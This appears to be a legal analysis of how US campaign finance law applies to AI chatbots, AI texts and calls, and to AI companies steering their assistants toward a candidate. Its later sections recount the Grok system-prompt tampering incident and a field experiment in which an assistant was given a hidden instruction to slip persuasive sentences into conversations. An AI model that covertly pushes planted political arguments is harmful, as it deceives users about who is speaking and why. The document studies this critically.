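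These facts met nearly all of the test, and the answer depended on whether the script and leaflets were public communications. The statutory list of these doesn't mention canvassing, so the commissioners had to decide whether it fell under the catch-all term at the end, "general public political advertising".

The commissioners concluded that it did not, partly because the group, like Senator Hassan's campaign in the 2022 opinion, was not buying access to anyone else's audience. The canvassing vendors had no earlier relationship with the voters and did not choose which voters to contact. The commissioners also relied on the form of contact, describing canvassing as a traditional grassroots activity involving "individual people talking face-to-face with voters" and contrasting it with television, mass mailings and telephone banks.

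That left 109.20, which covers coordinated spending that is "not made for a coordinated communication under 11 CFR 109.21". The commissioners had just found that canvassing was not a coordinated communication, so it seemed to fall under this rule. They instead followed the FEC's 2003 explanation of the rule, under which it applies to spending not made for communications of any kind. They used a definition of "communication" from Black's Law Dictionary and found that the script and leaflets met it. They also noted that the canvassers would do no other work for the group. Since neither rule covered the spending, it did not count as a contribution.

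The vote was four to two, with three Republicans and one Democrat in the majority. An alternative draft that reached the opposite result failed by the same margin. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the draft likened paid canvassing to phone banks and mass mailings and noted earlier FEC findings that material handed out door to door can be general public political advertising.

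### Does the reasoning extend to an AI?

An outside group that plans AI texts with a candidate would want those texts treated like the canvassing in the Texas opinion. Its best argument is that the texting firm only delivers the messages, much as the Texas vendors only supplied people. A campaign could make the same argument for its own texts. The Texas opinion also helps the group more than the opinion on Hassan's texts, because Hassan's recipients had signed up. Texas Majority PAC's voters had not asked for a visit, and the commissioners still found no public communication.

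The group could add that a chat with its bot is more like a personal conversation than the canvass was, because the bot would respond to what each voter wrote, while the canvassers were to read much the same script at every door.

The weakness in the audience argument is that it would also exempt messages that Congress expressly covered. A group that mails 100,000 letters to addresses it chose has not bought anyone's audience, since the postal service only delivers them. The same is true of phone banks, and both are on the statutory list. The Texas opinion must therefore have relied heavily on face-to-face contact, which a chatbot lacks. Talking with one voter at a time does not help the group either, because phone bank callers do that too, and the commissioners named phone banks as an example of something that is not canvassing.

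The case for treating unsolicited AI texts as public communications looks slightly stronger, because they are more like mail and phone banks than door-to-door canvassing. But the FEC has never ruled on them. It wrote only that advertising "typically" involves paying to reach someone else's audience, so future commissioners could decide either way.

AI phone calls more clearly count as public communications, because the definition lists telephone banks. A group doesn't need to rely on the canvassing opinion for a chatbot on its own website, because the internet exception already covers it.

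The commissioners' reading of 109.20 extends more easily to chatbots. Their dictionary definition includes any interchange of ideas by speech or writing, which describes a chat at least as well as a leaflet. But the reading protects only money spent on communicating. Texas Majority PAC divided its costs into producing the material, distributing it, and storing and analysing voters' answers, and it asked about 109.20 only for production and distribution. It also said it would not offer to drive voters to the polls. A chatbot contract can combine all of these. Convos, for example, analyses voters' questions for its clients, and a more capable agent might book someone a ride to the polling station. Under the opinion, a group can't assume that the analysis or the ride escapes 109.20.

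The opinion may also not cover a group because of the source material it uses. Texas Majority PAC said that it would not republish any candidate's campaign material. Vendors such as Convos build a bot from the candidate's biography and policy papers. If an outside group's bot repeated long passages from those documents, the group would probably be republishing them. The FEC's rules allow brief quotations within a group's own argument, but a group can't know in advance how much its bot will quote.

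A court decision later in 2024 made the FEC's broad reading of its exceptions riskier to rely on. The case concerned Correct the Record, a committee that openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and claimed the internet exception for its spending. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the exception did not cover every expense "even remotely or tangentially related" to something that ends up online. For a bot like Dean.Bot, the decision suggests that the replies may be exempt, but that polling, research or staff time behind them is not if the candidate helped plan that work.

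### Voters' answers as a gift

Texas Majority PAC also asked whether it could give a federal candidate the answers its canvassers recorded. The commissioners said it could, but that handing them over for less than the market price would be an in-kind contribution. The group had described the data as an asset it could sell or rent, so there was little dispute that the data had value. It could thus pay canvassers for unlimited persuasion on a candidate's behalf without making a contribution, but giving the candidate the voters' answers for free would be a contribution, however little they were worth.

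The FEC had taken a similar position towards Ready for Ron, a committee that urged Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to run for president. The committee collected contact details from people who signed its petition and wanted to give him the list for free. The FEC considered the list a contribution, subject to the legal limits, once DeSantis was a candidate or exploring a run. The group sued, arguing in *Ready for Ron v. FEC* that the petition was political speech, but a federal judge in Washington ruled against it in 2023. The political speech argument would be harder to make for a chatbot's transcripts, because the voters who wrote to the bot were not asking anyone to pass a message to the candidate.

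Chatbot transcripts are more useful to a campaign than a canvasser's record of answers to scripted questions, because they contain the voter's own words and objections and show which reply came just before the voter softened or stopped writing. A campaign could use them to choose whom to contact again and to improve its own bot.

The transcripts' price is harder to establish. FEC rules define it as what the goods would cost in the market where people ordinarily buy them, and there is no obvious market for records of AI conversations with voters. The closest official guide may be the FEC's rule on opinion polls. If a group buys a poll and a campaign accepts the results, the campaign has received a contribution. The value of that contribution falls to half after 15 days, to 5 percent after 60 days and to nothing after 180. Transcripts could lose their value more slowly, since a voter's worries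 about a hospital closure may last until election day.

### $400,000 spent in four ways

Suppose a super PAC's director meets a House candidate in September, and they discuss in detail which voters the campaign is failing to reach. In October the super PAC spends $400,000 on messages urging people in the district to vote for the candidate, drawing on what it learned. Whatever it buys will meet the payment and conduct parts of the coordination test, so the legal result depends on the medium.

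| What the super PAC does | Is it a contribution? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a television advertisement | Yes, of $400,000 | Clear |
| Hires canvassers to read a script at the door | No | Clear while the Texas opinion stands, but a lawsuit challenges it |
| Has an AI phone voters | Probably, of $400,000 | Depends on whether more than 500 calls in 30 days are substantially similar |
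| Has an AI text voters who did not sign up | Uncertain | Depends on whether texts are general public political advertising |
| Gives the campaign the AI's transcripts free | Yes, at their market price | Clear in principle, but the price is uncertain |

A super PAC may not contribute to a candidate in any amount, so any spending that meets the coordination test is illegal, and the candidate may not knowingly accept it. If the FEC decided that the texts were public communications, the super PAC would have made an illegal contribution more than a hundred times the $3,500 an individual may give. If it decided they were not, the super PAC could legally have spent $4 million in the same way.

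The AI phone calls are riskier than the texts because the super PAC would very likely use the same opening script for every call. It could argue that the conversations diverged after the greeting, but that argument is untested. The FCC's consent rule for AI voices would also apply.

Giving the campaign the transcripts for free would be a contribution, even if the texts themselves were legal. If 6,000 voters answered the texts and campaigns would pay $5 for each transcript, the contribution would be $30,000. The super PAC could instead sell the transcripts to the campaign for $30,000, and the campaign would report an ordinary purchase. If the super PAC charged $1 each because nobody knew the right price, the remaining $24,000 would be a contribution.

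A super PAC that wanted to avoid all this could skip the September meeting and work only from public information. Its spending would then be independent and unlimited in all four media. A group that wants to work with the candidate can't get an official answer about texts until the FEC regains its quorum. It also couldn't safely rely on the canvassing opinion, because software that texts people at home differs from a canvasser at their door in the respect the commissioners emphasised.

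### The challenge to the canvassing opinion

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours stricter campaign finance rules, sued the FEC on 6 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, asking it to set the opinion aside. The group mainly argues that the statute covers all expenditures made in cooperation with a candidate and makes no exception for messages. The FEC acknowledged in the opinion that the canvassing costs were expenditures, which the group says should have settled the question. The complaint cites a 2005 appeals court ruling that the FEC may use content rules to determine which spending is meant to influence an election, but may not use them to exempt spending that is plainly meant to do so.

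The group also argues that the FEC misread its own regulation. Section 109.20 excludes only spending on a coordinated communication "under 11 CFR 109.21", so a message that fails the 109.21 test should still be covered by 109.20. This is a strong textual argument. In reply, the FEC would have to rely mainly on its 2003 explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text.

According to the complaint, groups quickly used the opinion to run very large programmes that were barely documented in public records. Turning Point Action, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, said publicly that it was coordinating with the 2024 Trump campaign on a door-knocking operation that the complaint puts at more than $100 million. It reported none of that spending to the FEC. America PAC, which Elon Musk largely funded, reported more than $97 million of canvassing as independent expenditures.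 Turnout for America listed about $26.1 million as ordinary spending and did not name the candidates it supported. None of the filings that the Campaign Legal Center reviewed showed whether the canvassing was coordinated, and the candidates reported no matching contributions. If the opinion extends to AI texts, a nonprofit could let a candidate shape its chatbot's arguments to a million voters, possibly without reporting anything.

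In its reply of 10 July, *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Answer* (2026), the FEC denies that the opinion broke the law and says it has too little information to confirm or deny what the outside groups did. It admits that the court has jurisdiction under the general federal statute, but also lists lack of jurisdiction as a defence.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) wants to join the case on the FEC's side. It says it relies on the opinion to work with other organisations on canvassing and would have to stop at once if the court set the opinion aside. It also argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that an FEC without a quorum has no authority to defend itself. The FEC does not oppose the RNC's entry but rejects that claim in *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Response to Motion to Intervene* (2026), arguing that the law requires four votes only for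 defending certain kinds of case. The Campaign Legal Center opposes the RNC's entry in *Plaintiff's Opposition to Republican National Committee's Motion to Intervene* (2026), calling the dispute a straightforward question of law. It says it would accept the RNC as a friend of the court, which can file arguments without becoming a party.

Judge Ana Reyes asked for a briefing schedule and offered to hear oral argument on the RNC's request if a junior lawyer presented it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Minute Order* (2026). As of 18 August 2026, the FEC's list of filings ended with the RNC's reply of 27 July and showed no ruling on the request or the opinion itself.

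The effect on chatbots would depend on the court's reasoning if the Campaign Legal Center wins. If the court decides that paid canvassing is general public political advertising, AI texts would very probably be as well, but a chatbot on a group's own website would stay outside the test. If the court instead holds that 109.20 covers every coordinated message that 109.21 misses, a bot like Dean.Bot would also count as a contribution whenever the candidate helped to plan it. Groups would then have a strong case that the internet exception protects them, and the courts would have to decide how much of that exception survives.

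### Political parties after June 2026

Political parties no longer need the canvassing opinion to run a chatbot with their own candidates. On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the 6–3 majority opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The Court overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits out of concern that donors would use parties to get around the cap on gifts to candidates.

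According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the majority recognised only one legitimate purpose for restricting campaign money, to prevent the exchange of contributions for official favours or the appearance of it. The majority thought other rules already served that purpose, because the law caps contributions to candidates, counts a donation to a party as a contribution to a candidate if the donor earmarks it for that candidate, and requires parties and candidates to publish what they receive and spend.

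A national party committee could therefore spend the hypothetical $400,000 on AI texts in a general election, write the bot's instructions with the candidate's staff and share every transcript with them. It would have to report the spending, but there would be no limit on it. The party would be at a disadvantage in fundraising, because it must collect its money in capped amounts, while We Deserve Better could take $1 million from Ackman alone. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* points out that the ruling does not change how much individuals and PACs may contribute. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, still expect that donors may find national parties more attractive than before.

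The RNC wants to take the ruling further and claims a constitutional right to collaborate with supporters and allied organisations on contacting voters, regardless of FEC regulations. The majority's reasoning gives that claim limited support. The justices thought party coordination was safe partly because the law caps donations to parties, but it does not cap donations to super PACs. A donor who put $10 million into a chatbot that the candidate designed would be giving the candidate something close to $10 million in cash. The Court cited this danger in *Buckley* when it let Congress treat coordinated spending as a contribution.

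## An AI company that tunes its assistant to favour a candidate

Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone altered the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X, and continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar exchange that began with a pitcher's salary.

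xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had got round its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock. Elon Musk had himself accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", SpaceDaily noted.

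One edit to Grok's hidden instructions changed what it told people, whatever they asked about. Users noticed at once because the remarks were so out of place, and none concerned an American candidate. But a company could make a similar edit more subtly. Suppose Smith is now running for president, and in September an American AI company adds a line to its assistant's system prompt telling it to mention Smith's record favourably when a user raises taxes, jobs or health care. Nobody pays the company to do this. Federal law bars corporations from contributing to candidates, so the question is whether the company has made an illegal contribution.

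### Value, and the candidate's involvement

The ban on corporate contributions is in section 30118 of title 52 of the US Code. Whether it applies here depends on two phrases in the definition of a contribution, which must be something "of value" given "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election.

It is debatable whether favourable treatment by an assistant has value in this sense. In *Ready for Ron v. Federal Election Commission* (2023), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the statute's terms "capacious". Two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, took a narrower view in *Statement of Reasons* (2021), after a user complained that Twitter had refused to verify an account with its blue tick. They wrote that a blue tick could raise someone's profile but had no market price, because nobody could buy or transfer one at the time, and so could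 not be a contribution. They contrasted it with followers and views, which people do buy.

AI companies don't ordinarily sell favourable treatment by their assistants, which makes it similar to the blue tick. But its effect is closer to that of advertising, and the FEC lists "advertising services" among in-kind contributions. A complainant would have a stronger case against a company that already sells advertisements in its assistant, because they could cite the price of those advertisements.

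The FEC's treatment of X suggests that the case would not be simple even if Smith's staff had asked for the instruction. On 12 August 2024, X livestreamed a conversation of more than two hours between Musk and Donald Trump, in which Musk backed Trump's candidacy. About a million people listened. End Citizens United, a group that campaigns for tighter campaign finance rules, complained that X had paid for a virtual campaign event.

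In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025), the commissioners assumed for the sake of argument that X had met the payment part of the coordination test and that Trump, by taking part, had met the conduct part. The complaint still failed the content part. X had hosted the event on its own platform and had not paid to place it on anyone else's, so it was not a public communication. The commissioners voted four to none to dismiss the complaint, according to the FEC's *MUR #8301* (a MUR, or "matter under review", is an enforcement case).

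The exception that would have protected Dean.Bot would let a company and a candidate together write the instruction that steers the assistant in the candidate's favour, as long as the answers appeared on the company's own website or app. The company would be less protected if it had paid a phone maker to install the assistant, and the pending lawsuit over the canvassing opinion could weaken the exception.

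### The commercial-purpose rule

Most complaints against technology companies have failed because of the requirement that a company act "for the purpose of influencing" an election. The FEC has long held that a company acting for genuine commercial reasons lacks that purpose, even when a candidate benefits. It applied this rule to the distributors of the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*. It also applied it to World Wrestling Entertainment when a senior executive demanded that a newspaper retract a negative article about Linda McMahon, the company's owner and a Senate candidate.

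The best-known application concerns the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails that it said came from the laptop, and Twitter stopped users from posting links to the articles. Within two days, the Republican National Committee complained that Twitter was providing the Biden campaign with a media service for which the campaign would "gladly pay a significant price".

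The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) explains why the commissioners disagreed. Twitter already had written rules against sharing hacked material and private information. Law enforcement agencies had warned it that foreign governments might leak hacked documents, possibly about Hunter Biden, and the Post's images showed unredacted email addresses and phone numbers. The commissioners did not decide whether the emails were hacked, because it was enough that Twitter had thought so at the time and had applied an existing policy, which it had adopted to protect its brand and keep its advertisers. The complainants argued that Twitter had let users share a New York Times story about Trump's tax returns, but the Times had described the returns without republishing them.

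All six commissioners voted to drop the case, and five approved this reasoning (FEC, *MUR #7821*). They split four to two on a related Twitter complaint (FEC, *MUR #7841*).

Three Republican committees complained that Google had made an illegal contribution to Democrats through Gmail's spam filter. This was a harder test of the rule because researchers at North Carolina State University had measured the filter's bias. They set up 102 email accounts, signed them up for campaign emails from 2020 candidates of both parties, and tracked for five months which emails reached the inbox. In accounts where the mail was left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican emails to spam and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Microsoft's Outlook sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam than Republican ones.

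The gap in Gmail nearly vanished in accounts whose owners moved campaign emails out of the spam folder, and the researchers saw no reason to believe that any of the companies intended to influence voters. Google pointed out that only 34 of the accounts were Gmail accounts, but it did not explain the gap. In the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023), the commissioners found that they didn't need an explanation. Even if the study was sound, an unequal effect does not turn a service into a contribution when the company's reason for providing it is commercial, and Google filters spam to make Gmail worth using.

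Google had meanwhile asked whether it could exempt campaigns from the filter. Under its proposed pilot, bulk emails from registered candidate and party committees would go to the inbox until the recipient opted out. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022) approved the plan, partly because the law values a gift by the usual charge for it, and Gmail is free. The commissioners also accepted that Google had business reasons for starting with political senders, which were to protect its reputation before an election and to collect data, and they relied on its promise to treat the parties alike. A draft opinion that the FEC did not adopt would have treated the pilot as a prohibited corporate contribution.

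### Does steering have a commercial purpose?

These decisions protect a company whose assistant favours one side as a by-product of a general rule, as in the Gmail case. For instance, an assistant that declines to repeat unproven accusations will sometimes spare one candidate more than another.

A company that openly sold a conservative or a progressive assistant would probably be safe too. Dickerson and Trainor argued in their *Supplemental Statement of Reasons* on the laptop case that a commercial product need not be politically neutral. They cited a 2017 opinion that let an app feature only Democratic candidates because its makers thought this would best attract users. The commissioners also seemed untroubled by a later request, described in the law firm Wiley's *FEC Advisory Opinion Roundup*, involving a company whose algorithm would promote particular candidates to particular donors.

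The hidden line about Smith is a much weaker case than Twitter's. Twitter could point to published rules and to warnings in its reports to investors that poor content would hurt its business. A company that steers users in secret can't say that it is giving customers what they came for. It might say that Smith would tax it less, which is a business reason. But the company would get that benefit only if Smith won, so by making this argument it would come close to admitting an electoral purpose. Dickerson and Trainor's own version of the rule does not protect decisions made to encourage Americans to vote one way or another.

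MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, accuses the FEC of inventing the rule to excuse "Big Tech censorship". It complains that a person who buys an advertisement for a candidate must report it, while a platform could suppress that advertisement, or run it free, without consequence. The words "for the purpose of" do give the commissioners a basis for asking about motive, but they don't require the electoral purpose to be the only one. The FEC has not had to deal with a technology company that plainly had both an electoral and a commercial purpose.

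Proof would be the greater obstacle. The FEC opens an investigation only if it has evidence, and in the Gmail matter a gap of 59 percentage points was not enough evidence of purpose. Researchers who asked an assistant thousands of test questions and found that its answers favoured Smith would have much the same problem as the spam researchers. To show purpose, they would need the instruction itself or an employee who had seen it.

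### The press exemption

A newspaper can endorse a candidate without making a contribution, because the law exempts the cost of covering or carrying "a news story, commentary, or editorial". FEC regulations extend the exemption to websites and electronic publications. An outlet loses it if a party, a political committee or a candidate owns or controls the outlet. The exemption would be more useful to an AI company than the commercial-purpose rule, because it doesn't depend on the publisher's motives.

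Sean Cooksey, another Republican commissioner, argued in *Statement of Reasons* that the laptop case should be decided this way because Twitter was a publisher and could favour whom it liked. He doubted that the record showed whether Twitter had applied a neutral policy or had helped Biden, and he thought it made no difference. He relied on earlier opinions that had exempted a partisan blog network and an app that selected news by algorithm. Dickerson and Trainor agreed, noting that 15 percent of American adults regularly got news on Twitter. The three were one short of a majority on the six-member commission, and all have since left the FEC.

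An assistant that summarises the day's campaign news is similar to the news-selecting app. Most of what assistants do is nothing like journalism. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But the exemption can cover a company from outside the news business when it does something journalistic, so an answer about the presidential race might qualify even if people mostly use the same assistant for other tasks.

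The FEC also asks whether the material is available to the general public and comparable in form to what the outlet ordinarily issues. Anyone can use an assistant, though only the user who gets an answer sees it. The exemption would fit biased political answers better than insertions like Grok's, because a slanted reply to a question about Smith looks like any other reply, while a plug for Smith at the end of a baseball answer does not. End Citizens United made a similar point about the Musk livestream, which it said was unlike X's regular activities, and the commissioners dismissed the complaint without deciding it.

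They also avoided the issue when Trump's 2024 campaign complained, according to Common Dreams, that the Washington Post had used its online advertising to promote Kamala Harris. In February 2025 the commissioners unanimously rejected the complaint as a poor use of the agency's resources. Trainor and Dickerson added in their *Statement of Reasons* that every American, not just the press, has the same right as the Post to support or oppose candidates.

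### Steering without the candidate's help

If Smith's campaign knows nothing about the instruction, the company has made no contribution. In that case, if the assistant's answers contain express advocacy, such as telling a user that Smith has the better tax plan and deserves the user's vote in November, the company has made an independent expenditure, which a corporation may make without limit.

Section 30104 would then require the company, as a spender that isn't a political committee, to file a report once its independent expenditures pass $250 in a calendar year. In the last weeks before an election, it would have to report expenditures of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. It probably would not have to tell users anything, because the disclaimer rule applies to such a company only when it makes public communications, and its own app isn't one.

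A company that sells to the federal government is more restricted, because contractors may not make independent expenditures. If its assistant urged a vote for Smith, the company could break the law even if it had never spoken to Smith's staff. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on contractors' contributions in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), but it did not rule on the ban on independent spending, against which a company would have a stronger constitutional argument.

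All of this depends on express advocacy, which a careful company can avoid. The hypothetical instruction only asks for a favourable mention. An assistant that calls Smith's hospital plan well costed and dwells on an opponent's failures, without mentioning voting, will usually fall outside the definition. The rules for broadcasts that name a candidate shortly before an election don't apply online. So the company could steer millions of conversations towards Smith without having to file a report, include a disclaimer or stay within a limit, as long as it told the assistant not to mention voting. Steering on an issue, as Grok did on South Africa, is even further from what campaign finance law covers.

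If a user asks the steered assistant whom to vote for and it answers "Smith", that answer comes close to express advocacy, whatever the company intended.

### Foreign-owned assistants

Section 30121's ban on foreign spending extends to state and local elections. It applies to companies that are organised or have their main place of business abroad, such as France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Neither could lawfully instruct its assistant to urge Americans to vote for Smith, with or without Smith's involvement.

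The ban on foreign spending in elections, like the reporting rules, doesn't cover all speech that could help a candidate. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a three-judge court upheld the ban on the ground that a country may keep foreigners out of its self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The three-judge court read the ban as covering contributions and express advocacy, but not foreigners' speech on political issues. A Chinese company could therefore have its assistant praise Smith's trade policy to American users all autumn. Even where the ban did apply, the FEC would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office.

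FEC regulations also forbid foreign nationals from taking part, even indirectly, in an American company's decisions about election spending. An engineer on a temporary work visa could therefore break the law by helping to decide on an instruction that made the assistant endorse Smith. The ban doesn't cover permanent residents, because the statute doesn't count them as foreign nationals.

### Is a steered answer the company's speech?

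If Congress tried to close these gaps, an AI company would argue that its assistant's answers are protected speech. Its best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere to get a balance of views it prefers. A law requiring assistants to be even-handed about candidates would conflict with that reasoning.

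The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, wondered whether a company is expressing anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI. That doubt is most serious for a bias nobody chose, such as one that emerges in training. It is weaker when an employee writes an instruction such as "mention Smith's record favourably", because a person has chosen the message.

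A company can't count on courts to treat chatbot output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The case concerned a fictional character's replies, which carried no political message from the company, so it is a limited guide to how courts would treat deliberate steering.

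The government is on stronger ground when it requires disclosure. The court's reasoning for upholding disclaimers in *Citizens United* applies here too, because a user who mistakes a planted argument for neutral help can't judge who is making it. But the law upheld there covered express advocacy and certain broadcasts, and a rule covering every political slant in an assistant would reach much further.

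The company's two main defences are also hard to combine, because showing a commercial purpose means denying that it was trying to elect Smith, while it would want to say that it was in order to claim the fullest protection for political speech. MRC Free Speech America makes a related complaint about Google and Twitter, which it says repeatedly told courts that they had no speech interest of their own in what users posted. An AI company could hardly say that about answers its own assistant writes.

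### What eight weeks of covert steering did

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much a company could gain from such an instruction. Their field experiment, which they reported in November 2026, is the closest anyone has come to the hypothetical case. They built a working assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. In August the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

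- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people got the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people got the ordinary assistant and then, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or welfare, but at most once per conversation and only if they fitted.

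After eight weeks, covert steering had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also treated one question about payments of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. Covert steering shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which chance could easily explain, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

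Much of the gap exists because the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the steered group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page, but 40 percent of the group had still not heard the argument by the end of the eight weeks. They had chosen the issue because they expected it to come up often. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on their platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

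The scarcity of arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Adjusting for people who never heard the argument only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The planted sentences totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open one, so passing remarks may be a weak form of argument. The models were able to persuade people in a separate test with assigned conversations, where both shifted views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

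The steered group was also more likely to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and people didn't use the assistant less during the study. These differences bear on the legal question because a company that annoys its customers to help Smith will find it harder to argue that its decision was commercial.

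The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade or give it slanted sources. But they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Because the effect was so small, the researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

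### What the favour would be worth

If a company's steering of its assistant ever counted as a contribution or an independent expenditure, someone would have to put a dollar value on it. The experiment allows a rough estimate. Its steered participants each received about 2.2 covert arguments in eight weeks, so an assistant with 10 million American users would deliver about 22 million in the same period. I assume that generating a million tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, costs $10, and that showing someone an online advertisement costs three cents. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on a candidate's popularity, which is also small, so one advertisement per user is a reasonable substitute for the steering.

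| Way of pricing the steering | Value for 10 million users |
|---|---|
| What users normally pay for an answer on a free assistant | $0 |
| Cost of generating the extra 54 words each time | About $16,000 |
| One advertisement shown to each user | $300,000 |

The prices are assumptions, and real users would probably hear fewer arguments than paid participants did. The main difficulty is that the methods give very different amounts. The FEC's reasoning about Gmail supports using the top row, because it treated the usual charge for a free service as zero, but Google was offering both parties the same thing. Advertising is a better comparison when a company favours one candidate. For an independent expenditure, which the company reports at what it spent, the cost of generating the words seems the natural measure. By that measure, the company would pass the $250 reporting threshold after about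 350,000 covert remarks, if they contained express advocacy.

On this evidence, the gap in the law matters less than the experiments with assigned conversations suggest. Covertly tuning an assistant to favour a candidate has about the same effect as an advertisement, and a company whose assistant argues openly is easier to catch. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

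The researchers tested only one policy, and few Americans have firm views about it. They would expect smaller effects in a presidential race, where most voters already know which party they support. Effects could be larger in a primary or a race for county judge, where many voters have never heard of the candidates and a single favourable sentence may be most of what they learn. A company can also favour a candidate through the assistant's answers to users' questions, for example by leaving out the scandal when a user asks about Smith. Such questions are rare, as elections and voting made up about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But people who ask them want an answer, and the experiment didn't measure how far a slanted one would sway them.

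## Paying to appear in an assistant's answers

A campaign that wants to appear in someone else's assistant usually has to pay somebody, whereas a company that steers its own assistant may spend almost nothing. The campaign's duties under US law depend on who receives the money. It might buy a labelled advertisement beside or within a chat. It might buy a paid answer, where the assistant's owner changes what the assistant tells users or shows a favourable reply more often. Or it might hire a consultant to rewrite web pages so that assistants describe the candidate well. The industry calls this last service answer engine optimisation, and it works because current assistants search the web when someone asks about an election.

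### Political advertising in ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since early 2026. By August it had extended the programme to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which says ads don't change ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bans ads for or against a candidate, party, referendum or public policy. It also bans government announcements and ads that encourage people to vote. OpenAI keeps all ads out of conversations that involve campaigning or political persuasion. A party's paid link to its housing plan beneath an answer about rent would break the rules, even though a chat about rent isn't itself political.

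OpenAI adopted this ban voluntarily and can drop it. The company describes political ads as "currently disallowed", and it has already relaxed other ad restrictions. In April it ended its blanket exclusion of ads from medical, legal and financial conversations, and in August it updated its policy to permit ads for legal services in the United States.

Google's search engine often puts an AI-written summary called an AI Overview at the top of the results. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* bars political ads inside the summary, but ads can still run above and below it. Under Google's *Political content* policy, American campaigns may advertise once Google has verified them, and most of their ads automatically show a "Paid for by" line. A Senate candidate can therefore probably buy an ad above or below an AI Overview, but not inside one. Google refuses election ads in the European Union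 and Brazil, and in Canada during federal election periods.

AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, also carries ads, which Google labels "Sponsored". *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google was extending them to ten more countries in October and, in the United States, adding them to follow-up questions. Google's rule against political ads inside AI Overviews doesn't mention AI Mode, but Google probably keeps them out of both. It did so with healthcare ads, another excluded category, until it began a small American test in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google breaks healthcare ad ban in AI Mode*.

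The separate Gemini app had no ads as of early December. Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reported that the head of Google DeepMind said in January there were no plans for any, but that another executive later declined to rule them out. Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) reports that a DeepMind job listing now refers to ads based on users' conversations. Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant since 2023, and the search company Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions in 2024, according to the marketer Chris Ungureanu.

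### What campaigns bought instead

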